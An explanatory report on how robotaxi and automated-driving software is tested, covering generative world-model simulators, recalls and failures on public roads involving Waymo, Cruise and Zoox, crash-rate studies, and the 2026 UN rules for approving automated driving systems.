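A generative world model is a neural network that produces the next moments of sensor data from what has happened so far and what the car is doing, so it can create a street that nobody recorded. Waymo (2026) announced one, the Waymo World Model, in February. It is adapted from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Further training enabled it to produce lidar data that matches the camera images.

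Engineers can control what the Waymo model generates by specifying the car's movements, arranging the road and its users, or requesting something like snow in a text prompt. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

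Waymo describes the results as highly realistic, but according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. The lidar data particularly need checking because ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements, and Waymo's cars have presumably recorded very few elephants. The model may therefore have to infer an elephant's lidar signature from its appearance, with almost no real examples to check it against.

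AlpaSim is an open-source driving simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that generates AlpaSim's camera images. The driving program sends AlpaSim a planned path. AlpaSim updates the vehicles' positions, and the system draws a simple sketch of the scene for each camera, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. OmniDreams turns the sketch into realistic video, using its earlier images and a written description of the weather and light. The driving program then uses the new images to plan again. OmniDreams doesn't generate lidar data.

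The four-camera version generates images in batches of 16 per camera. Each batch covers 0.53 seconds, and the car has to follow its planned path until the next one. In one of its tests, NVIDIA therefore made the driving programs replan every 0.53 seconds instead of ten times a second. In the cut-in example from earlier sections, where the gap closes at 10 m/s, a 0.53-second wait would add 5.3 m to the gap the ADS needs.

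NVIDIA tested how realistic the generated video was by running standard detection software on output from the single-camera version of OmniDreams. On a scale where 1 is perfect, vehicle detection scored 0.40 and lane detection 0.83. The published tables compare versions of OmniDreams but don't include scores for real video, so readers can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the generator. A separate measure of the difference between generated and real video, where lower is better, rose from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268 in the last five.

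NVIDIA also compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its reconstruction software, by running four driving programs through the same 501 scenes in each. Both simulators ranked the programs in the same order by collisions and departures from the road. The report overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. NuRec is also a simulator, and the comparison counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path. Three of the four programs were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so the order was fairly predictable. Further from the recorded path, OmniDreams's video remained much more realistic than NuRec's, but realistic video can still be wrong, for example by showing an empty pavement where people were standing.

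NVIDIA's web page *What are the best tools for AV engineers* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It reports that a driving model received an AlpaSim score of 0.81 on 910 scenarios, and presents this as proof that the platform can evaluate precisely. But the score measures the model's driving, and checking the simulator would require comparing its results with those of a real car.

### Events that nobody requested

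World models can generate situations that are missing from a developer's own recordings. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the company's new model lets it explore situations its fleet never observed. But the rare scenes in the announcement, such as the one with an elephant, came from written requests, so someone had to think of them first.

Engineers may think of a general hazard, such as flooding, and still miss a specific fault. Waymo published a generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac about ten weeks before one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. The announcement gives no result for the ADS in that scene, and a quiet flooded cul-de-sac is quite different from a flooded 40 mph road. To catch the San Antonio fault in simulation, engineers would have had to request the right kind of flood, generate water that affected the sensors realistically, and recognise that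 slowing down without stopping was the wrong response.

Engineers could also run a generator without specific requests, or have a language model write thousands of requests. Some of the results would surprise the engineers, and a few might expose a real fault that they could confirm on a track. Engineers can therefore find some unknown triggers this way, but only kinds that the generator can produce.

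Getting the frequencies right is even harder. OmniDreams was trained on about 21,500 hours of driving, or roughly 540,000 miles at an average of 25 mph. In the second of the two hypothetical towns described earlier, each kind of surprise occurs about once in a billion miles, so the chance that 540,000 miles include any particular kind is about 0.05%. General video collections contain many more oddities, but they don't record how many miles people drove without seeing one. People film tornadoes because they are rare, so the number of tornado videos doesn't show how often cars encounter one.

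NVIDIA's engineers also deliberately removed repetitive clips, such as straight motorway driving, from the training data and gave extra weight to rare weather and roadworks. This is a sensible way to teach a model to draw unusual scenes, but the model's output won't match how often scenes occur on real roads. The engineers also discarded clips whose automatic labels were too uncertain, and labels are likely to be uncertain when a clip shows an unfamiliar object.

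Simulated results can still make a real-world estimate more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses situations that a system has faced both in reality and in simulation, and measures how closely the two sets of results correlate. In the standard version of this technique, with plenty of extra simulations, a correlation of ρ reduces the variance of the real-world estimate to 1 − ρ² of its original value. If ρ is 0.9, the variance falls to 19% of its original value, so about a fifth as many real runs would give the same precision. The tester still needs those real runs, and they have to include enough failures to measure the correlation.

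### Who has to do the driving

Real frequencies have to come from real roads, but often a person can do the driving:

| What the developer needs to know | Who has to drive |
|---|---|
| How often floods, loose animals and tight cut-ins occur | Anyone, in a car that records them |
| How people drive around one another | Anyone; roadside cameras can record this too |
| What the ADS's sensors detect in heavy rain | Anyone, in a car with the same sensors |
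| How people behave around the ADS | The ADS |
| Which situations the ADS creates by its own driving | The ADS |

Developers can collect the first three kinds of data without exposing the public to the ADS. If the ADS also runs passively in the human-driven car, they can check its perception at the same time. Roadside cameras record everyone at a junction, including drivers outside a passing car's view, but they don't show the scene from the ADS's position.

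Recordings of human drivers lack the last two kinds of data. Scanlon and colleagues warn that people may misread an ADS's intentions or drive differently around it. A simulated driver trained only on human traffic would probably treat a robotaxi as another human driver. People's reactions may also change over time, as they learn they can safely cut in front of a cautious car.

The ADS may not have to drive far to reveal how people commonly react. If people react in a particular way once every 100 miles, cars with safety drivers could collect the 96 examples needed for a 20% margin of error in about 9,600 miles. For a reaction that occurs once every million miles, they would need to drive about 96 million miles.

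## Failures that public roads revealed

Recall filings, crash investigations and regulators' letters describe faults that were discovered only once an ADS was driving on public roads. For each fault, the useful questions are whether anyone could have foreseen the trigger and staged it off public roads, and whether a single car was enough to produce the failure.

In the US, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to NHTSA and recall them. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. The recall covers every car that runs the faulty software, which can be the whole fleet even if only one car has malfunctioned.

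### Two crashes that ended driverless programmes

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to EV Design & Manufacturing, the car struggled to identify her at the side of the road, then failed to predict that she would cross, and did not avoid her by steering or braking. A pedestrian stepping into the road is one of the most foreseeable hazards, and testers can stage it on a track with a dummy. A simulator that gives the ADS a ready-made list of objects would have hidden part of the fault, because the fault began in perception.

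In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

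Testers could have staged the Cruise crash with two vehicles and a dummy. But a search that ends each run at the first collision, as adaptive stress testing does, would have stopped before the car began dragging the pedestrian, so testers would have had to check what the car does after it hits a person.

### School buses

Waymo broadly deployed the release with the school-bus fault in mid-September 2025. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo dated the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on with the stop arm still out. Waymo found this event through its own fleet monitoring. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often and traced the cause. They updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions.

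The regulator, NHTSA, opened its inquiry after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) that the agency concluded there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week.

At that mileage, 12 citations in about seven weeks is one every 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had first driven the new release for 100,000 miles with safety drivers, the chance of an event serious enough for a citation would have been about 8%. The fault certainly occurred more often than it was cited, but a modest road test could still easily have missed it. A single simulation of a school bus in the right traffic might have exposed it.

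Testing with real buses didn't require public roads either. School Transportation News reports that in early December the Austin school district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo says it worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data help the ADS recognise a bus, but the August release failed in prediction, when the ADS computed that it was in the bus's way. A parked bus in an otherwise empty lot might therefore not have triggered the fault.

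The August software release doesn't explain every case. Atlanta's schools counted six since May 2025, and if the earliest was in May, it happened before the release. Waymo's filing refers to "increased rates" of passing buses, which suggests that its cars had sometimes done so before.

In a January 2026 case with a different cause, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its stop arms out. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the car from elsewhere, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A simulation of the automated driving system alone could not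 have produced this failure. Testers would have had to include the assistants, or send the car wrong answers and check whether it acted on them.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. An update can remove one cause and still leave cars passing school buses for other reasons, so repeating the original failing test isn't enough to show that the problem is gone.

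Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five passed the same bus in January, and School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, compared with 19 documented for Waymo. Calculating rates from those counts would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

### Water, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

The flood recall covered 3,791 cars. On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), which also mentions cars that stalled on a flooded street in Austin. The fleet had therefore already encountered flooding in San Antonio when water swept away another empty Waymo there on 20 April. Waymo introduced its temporary restrictions that day, as Fox Business' *Waymo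 recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports, but in May it was still developing a permanent fix.

The filing with NHTSA limits the fault to "higher speed roadways", so the trigger was a combination of water and road type. A developer that flooded a slow test lane might have seen the car stop correctly every time and wrongly concluded that it could handle flooding.

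Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 after incidents in freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, and had returned them by October. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of the later filings, counts eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November.

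California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving across the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A second recall followed, covering 4,488 cars. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, but they show that a known trigger can still cause failures, since Waymo had known about construction zones since at least June. Road crews arrange cones, patrol cars and construction vehicles in many different ways to close lanes, so a car that handles thirteen recreated closures may still misread a new one.

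On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over hand signals. In May, one of its cars stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic at a junction, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that the ADS did not continue to apply the officer's order while the officer was out of sight, according to Tiền Phong. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November.

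A metamorphic test would suit this fault. The relation would be that hiding an officer for two seconds shouldn't cancel the officer's order, and testing it would take only one simulated lorry driving between the car and the officer. But somebody has to think of the relation, and testers working on hand signals would naturally concentrate on whether the car understands the signals.

A crash doesn't always mean the car was at fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which would cut the collision's energy by about seven eighths. It also says an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Testers can easily stage the scene on a track with a dummy, but whether the car failed depends on the reference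 driver, particularly how slowly a careful person would have passed that SUV outside a school. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

### Smoke and emergency scenes

In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke. One had driven into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). Smoke is an obvious hazard near a fire, and testers can produce it on a track. Smoke, like water, is harder to simulate realistically for the sensors.

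In a letter to developers that month, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. It rejected the label "edge case" because emergency scenes are not rare.

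Mondaq (2026) notes that the letter names no company, sets no performance standard and is not a binding rule. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* argues that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest US fleet. The letter doesn't count the incidents, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it happens. NHTSA asked developers to bring their solutions to meetings by the end of July.

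Developers can easily put flares, cones and flashing lights on a test track. They could also have simulated an ambulance stuck behind a stopped robotaxi, but many automated searches would have counted that run as a success. If the safety score is the smallest distance to another vehicle, a car that parks across a fire station's exit without hitting anything scores well. The search needs a separate requirement that the car not get in the way, and most of the people who know what that requirement should contain are firefighters and paramedics.

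### When a whole fleet meets the same event

Robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Engadget reports that a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road in Wuhan, China. Human drivers also make mistakes when the traffic lights go out, but robotaxis in a fleet share software and a support centre, so many can fail at once.

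A car that handles a dark traffic light well when it is the only car may do much worse in a fleet that shares remote assistants. As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 40 assistants, and each request for help takes an assistant 30 seconds. The assistants can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks about once an hour, which makes 17 requests a minute, and no car waits long. In a power cut, each car asks for help at every dark junction, and it reaches one after every four minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 250 requests a minute, about three times what the assistants can answer.

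They can't keep moving, because they have to wait for answers. The fleet settles at the point where the cars still driving send exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer:

cars still driving = 80 requests a minute × 4 minutes = 320

The other 680 cars are stopped in the road at any moment, and each waits about 8.5 minutes for an assistant. A test with one car and one assistant would have shown only a 30-second pause.

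In this example, the trigger is the number of cars requesting support at once. Engineers could find it without driving on roads by sending thousands of simulated requests to the support centre and measuring the delays. But they would run that test only if they treated the fleet, its radio links and its staff as part of the system. A simulator that puts a single automated car among human drivers leaves these out.

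The failures in the San Antonio floods were also partly a fleet problem. Each car made its mistake separately, but one storm can put many cars in front of deep water on the same afternoon, before anyone has changed the software.

### Easy to rebuild, easy to miss

Engineers could rebuild most of these failures now, in a simulator or on a track. That doesn't mean they would have found them beforehand, because a general test of the hazard would often have missed the detail that mattered:

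| Failure | Hazard a tester would probably list | What the test also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | A pedestrian in the road | A run that continues after the first impact |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A stopped school bus | Traffic that leads the ADS to compute that it is in the way |
| School bus, January 2026 | A stopped school bus | A remote assistant who gives a wrong answer |
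| Flood, April 2026 | A flooded lane | A fast road |
| Hand signals, May 2026 | An officer directing traffic | A vehicle that hides the officer after the order |
| Blocked ambulances | An emergency vehicle | A score that penalises standing in the way |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Dark traffic lights | Hundreds of cars at the same time |

A competent team could have foreseen everything in the middle column and would have listed most of it. The right-hand column is obvious only in hindsight. If a team lists 50 hazards and 200 details that might complicate each one, it has 10,000 combinations to consider, and before the failure it has no reason to single out the one with the hidden officer.

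Public records can't show how often testing away from public roads succeeds, either, because a developer who finds a fault in simulation usually fixes it without publishing anything. If one company's tests caught 990 of 1,000 dangerous faults in its software and another's caught 10 of 20 (again, invented numbers), each company would have ten failures on public roads. Their recall records would look alike, even though the first company caught 99% of its faults before release and the second caught half.

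Some failures are also more likely to be recorded than others. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film any vehicle passing the stop arm, which is one reason so many of those cases are known. A robotaxi that frightens a cyclist on an empty street may leave no public record. Even the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA are incomplete. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the written descriptions had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely. Waymo appears so often here partly because it drives the most, so its long list of recalls doesn't show that its cars are worse than other companies' cars.

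### What driverless miles can measure

Driverless service shows how often an ADS crashes among real people, which no simulator or track can measure. An independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues, its researchers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, leaving out freeways:

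| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Engadget gives the figure as roughly 65% for "last year", but the study reports 68% for the whole period, which ended in 2024.

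The gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The overall human figure mostly reflects the places where people drive most, whereas Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city makes little difference, giving a human average of about 3.8 crashes per million miles and a reduction of 67%.

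A bigger uncertainty is what counts as a crash. During those years companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company name on the door. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did.

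The researchers judged that 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars were of a kind that people normally report. Counting only those 64 puts Waymo's crash rate below the human rate. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate, but it would compare every scrape by a robotaxi with only the crashes that people report. The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but Waymo's rate would match the human one only if they had wrongly excluded 139 of the other 308 incidents.

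The study found that, across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in 16% of the incidents it excluded. If the same share of Waymo's excluded incidents belonged in the count, Waymo's total would rise to about 113, or 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate. Waymo's advantage therefore looks solid, though its exact size seems uncertain.

Injury crashes were 81% rarer, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving. There were too few crashes involving people outside the car to conclude much about their safety. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

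No Waymo car had a fatal crash in the 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

The study also covers only one company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash. The result is also an average over four years in which the software changed. It covers only ordinary streets, so it can't be applied to the freeway driving that Waymo later began and then suspended.

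Waymo's own analyses cover more miles. Claims Journal (2026) reports Waymo's figure of 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over the 170 million miles reached by 2026, but adds that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Serious crashes are a fairer comparison in one respect, because people rarely fail to report them, but there are far fewer to count. The 170 million miles are also still short of the 275 million that RAND calculated for a car with no deaths.

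A lower crash rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. In Streetsblog NYC (2026), the journalist David Zipper argues that robotaxis may lead people to take more car trips or give up public transport. If robotaxis crash 68% less per mile, people would have to travel a little over three times as far in them before total crashes rose. That is a large increase, though empty cars driving between passengers also add mileage.

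Crash rates also leave out many of the failures behind the recalls. The 12 school-bus citations, the 13 construction-zone incidents and the 11 closed freeway lanes involved no reported collisions, so they don't count toward Waymo's crash rate. A fleet can have a much better crash record than human drivers and still drive past children getting off a bus.

### What road testing costs

When faults appear on public roads, other people are present. Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus event and the end of the software update. On 20 November, after counting five more violations, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News.

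The people inside the test cars are also at risk. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises data that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US workplace-safety agency. In 2024 and 2025, test drivers for Waymo and Zoox suffered at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving. One Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Another was hurt when the car unexpectedly reversed and the spinning steering wheel caught his hand.

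Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 of these injuries for 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. The true total may be higher, because the agency requires employers to report only some injuries. No one has published the miles these drivers covered, so their injury rate can't be compared with that of other driving jobs.

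Some of this harm looks avoidable. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars brake hard when the software wrongly detects something on the road, and that this was still happening in July 2026. Engineers can look for that fault by running the software in human-driven cars without giving it control.

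## What engineers and regulators accept as proof

Recall filings list failures that got past a developer's tests, but they rarely describe how engineers chose those tests. For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) interviewed 13 people about how engineers choose tests, between May and November 2022. The participants worked at four vehicle manufacturers and three IT firms in Sweden, and all had experience testing automated driving.

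The researchers started with people they already knew or could easily reach, and they counted driver-assistance features, such as emergency braking, as autonomous driving. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how engineers reason than of how common each practice is.

### How engineers choose what to test

The interviewees did not agree on what makes a scenario "critical". Ten meant one that could lead to harm. A sensor specialist meant any scenario in which a function fails, and another engineer meant very rare ones. One interviewee wanted to test every relevant scenario, because nobody knows which are critical until they have tried them. Two companies could therefore each claim to have tested all critical scenarios after testing quite different ones. Their cars may also need different tests, since a scene that makes a camera-only car fail may be easy for one with lidar.

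Engineers still chose most scenarios by hand, drawing on three sources:

| Source of scenarios | Example from the interviews | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | List a function's known weaknesses and the limits of its ODD, then write scenarios around them | Experts soon run out of new scenarios, and their sense of risk is subjective |
| Recorded data | Search hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving for whatever makes emergency braking trigger falsely | Collecting and labelling data is expensive, and a new set of sensors may require new recordings |
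| Automated search | Rotate or partly cover images to find ones that confuse a perception network | The results may be unrealistic or hard to learn from |

Very few interviewees described using automated search, although all of them were positive about it. Its use may have grown since 2022, as the work on Torc's truck planner suggests. Their main worry was whether the scenarios it found would be relevant. Two engineers wanted the search to take account of how often a scenario occurs in real traffic. Another thought that companies had too few dangerous scenarios and shouldn't worry much about irrelevant ones. A colleague in the field pointed out that electric scooters were once unknown and that aeroplanes have landed on roads. Accepting scenarios that may seem irrelevant seems right for finding faults, though not for estimating risk.

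All the interviewees used simulation, but none fully trusted it. One manufacturer did much of its testing of each software change by re-creating recorded scenes in a simulator. The interviewees complained that simulators reproduce sensor noise poorly and that the industry had no framework for judging simulator accuracy. One engineer warned that, without good simulated sensors, a search finds faults only in the software that comes after perception, and that fixing those faults might create new problems. The small-scale car experiments support this concern.

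Engineers also disagreed about whether a small ODD makes a complete list of dangers possible. One thought experts might be able to write such a list for a confined area. Another thought this highly unlikely even there, citing wheels that come off other vehicles, which cause many accidents and can arrive from anywhere.

If the list can never be complete, developers need evidence that the car can handle things nobody listed. An interviewee described a Tesla that encountered a horse-drawn carriage and could not classify it. He found it reasonable that nobody had tested for a carriage, but said the car should still slow down or pull over. Developers can test this response on a track with objects that are new to the software. It is harder to get right than it sounds, because a car can slow down and still go on into the hazard, as Waymo's car did at the flood in San Antonio.

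### Three views on when the public should meet the car

The Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, wants to keep prototypes off public roads until there are detailed national safety rules, according to *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, an article from the Reason Foundation, which opposes that view. A related position is that a vehicle should pass tests in simulation and on a track before it goes on public roads. People crossing the street have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and a developer can stage many obvious hazards without involving them.

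Sweden's "moose test", which checks whether a car rolls over when it swerves around a sudden obstacle, shows both the strength and the weakness of this position. Manufacturers can now find that fault before anyone buys the car. But one of Song and colleagues' interviewees recalled that engineers made the manoeuvre a standard test only after cars had rolled over doing it.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2020 against setting rules before allowing road tests. US regulators normally adopt technical standards written by private bodies, and those bodies were still working on theirs at the time. The foundation argued that banning road tests would delay the standards. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because ISO published the full SOTIF standard in 2022 and the UN rules also exist.

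A second view is that nobody can validate a simulator without data from the road. Chris Gerdes, who directed Stanford's automotive research centre, told a panel organised by NHTSA that without public-road testing his team wouldn't know how wrong its models were. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, described the usual cycle, in which engineers replay recordings from human-driven cars in simulation with the difficult parts exaggerated, then validate the new software on the road. He said this was far more efficient than using only simulators and closed courses.

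Gerdes is right that a model needs checking against the world it represents, but human-driven cars can collect much of the data for this, as they do in the first step of Urmson's cycle. George Nichols, who chaired an engineering committee on automated driving, also told the panel that carmakers had long tested new models on public roads. But he added that trained people had normally controlled the steering and brakes in those tests, which makes the precedent weak.

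The newsletter Understanding Robots takes the strictest view, that only large driverless commercial services reveal how well robotaxis perform. Its author took three rides with Waymo and one each with Zoox and Tesla in San Francisco, and found them all close to flawless. The worst moment came when the Zoox car reversed about 100 feet to get round a road sign. The author doesn't treat these rides as evidence that the three companies are equally good, and five rides are too few to show it. If they covered 25 miles (an invented figure), the failure-free formula would rule out only rates above about one failure every eight miles.

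The newsletter discounts smaller trials for several reasons. A company can choose easy routes, as Zoox may have done. A safety driver can rescue the car, so a supervised trial doesn't necessarily predict how the car will perform without one. Outsiders wouldn't learn much even from tens of millions of miles on a private track, because public roads are far more chaotic.

These are good reasons to doubt that a track can measure a crash rate, but a track can still show whether a car stops for a child, and a single repeatable failure there is enough to delay a release. A fleet smaller than Waymo's can also produce useful measurements. Tesla had 158 Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel, registered in Texas. If each drove 100 miles a day (also an invented figure), the fleet would cover about 5.8 million miles a year. By RAND's figures, eight months without an injury would show that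 its injury rate was no worse than the human one. Showing the same for deaths would take 48 years, or about two years for a fleet of 4,000, roughly Waymo's size.

The author admits that this is a chicken-and-egg problem, because the public wants to know that a car is safe before it is deployed at large scale, but that deployment is what would show it. He treats limited routes and safety drivers as intermediate steps. He also takes Tesla's expansion in Texas as a sign that the company believes in its technology, but warns that there is no good data yet on its safety. A company's confidence is weak evidence of safety, since Cruise presumably believed in its technology too.

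### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADSs), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two sets have the same technical requirements but work differently in law, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. Countries can instead write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law and either approve vehicles themselves or let manufacturers certify their own.

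An ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reports. The rules do not turn this into a list of tests with pass marks. While they were still drafts, a Japanese official who co-chaired the work said that they relied more on three other things, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life
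- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service

The law firm Sidley adds in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft required regular independent internal and external audits of the management system.

This suits the problem in one respect, because no short list of fixed tests could include the officer hidden behind a lorry. An auditor can ask a more general question, such as whether the company repeats its school-bus tests before every release. But deciding what counts as a "competent human driver" takes a lot of judgement. In the cut-in example, the choice of reference driver determined whether any of the crashes counted against the ADS.

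GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global regulation as requiring manufacturers to support the safety case with virtual, track and real-world testing. Simulation and track tests alone are therefore apparently not enough for approval. The summary gives no minimum mileage, so the required testing on public roads could be anything from a short trial with safety drivers to a long one.

The manufacturer's simulator has to meet credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the global regulation proposed two weeks before the vote would have required manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and software around it) covers and its limits. This would help when a simulator is accurate for vehicles cutting in but useless for floods.

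The authority also runs confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which these tests could be virtual, if they stayed within the toolchain's capabilities. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the tests could also take place at the edge of the ODD or outside it, which would help check what a car does when the weather changes mid-trip. The June amendment referred to cases in which confirmatory track testing "is conducted or required", so some approvals may not involve any. An authority might then approve a car it had never driven, relying on the manufacturer's track and road results.

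If a manufacturer claimed that its car stops at flooded lanes, its engineers would simulate floods, flood a lane on a track and add what they had learned on the road. If their simulator could represent only shallow water, they would have to record that limit, and passing a simulated deep-water test would not count as evidence. An assessor might then ask for a test on a faster road, because road speed was the detail that mattered in San Antonio.

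It is less certain that anyone would ask. Under the Commission's proposal, the assessor would consider the ADS feature, its ODD and the safety case when choosing scenarios, and might also consider the manufacturer's description of the system. An assessor who works from the manufacturer's documents can easily overlook the same problems the manufacturer did. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE proposed that assessors could ask for more scenarios or variations, along with the supporting evidence. SAE also noted that nobody can precisely repeat a real-world test, so checking evidence from one means trusting the manufacturer's records or running a different test.

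### What happens after release

After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data, UN News reports. The June amendment would have required cars to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates with thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence.

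Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so regulators are also interested in near misses and risky driving. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on two such indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time-to-collision, using recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance scored 0.883 and time-to-collision scored 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

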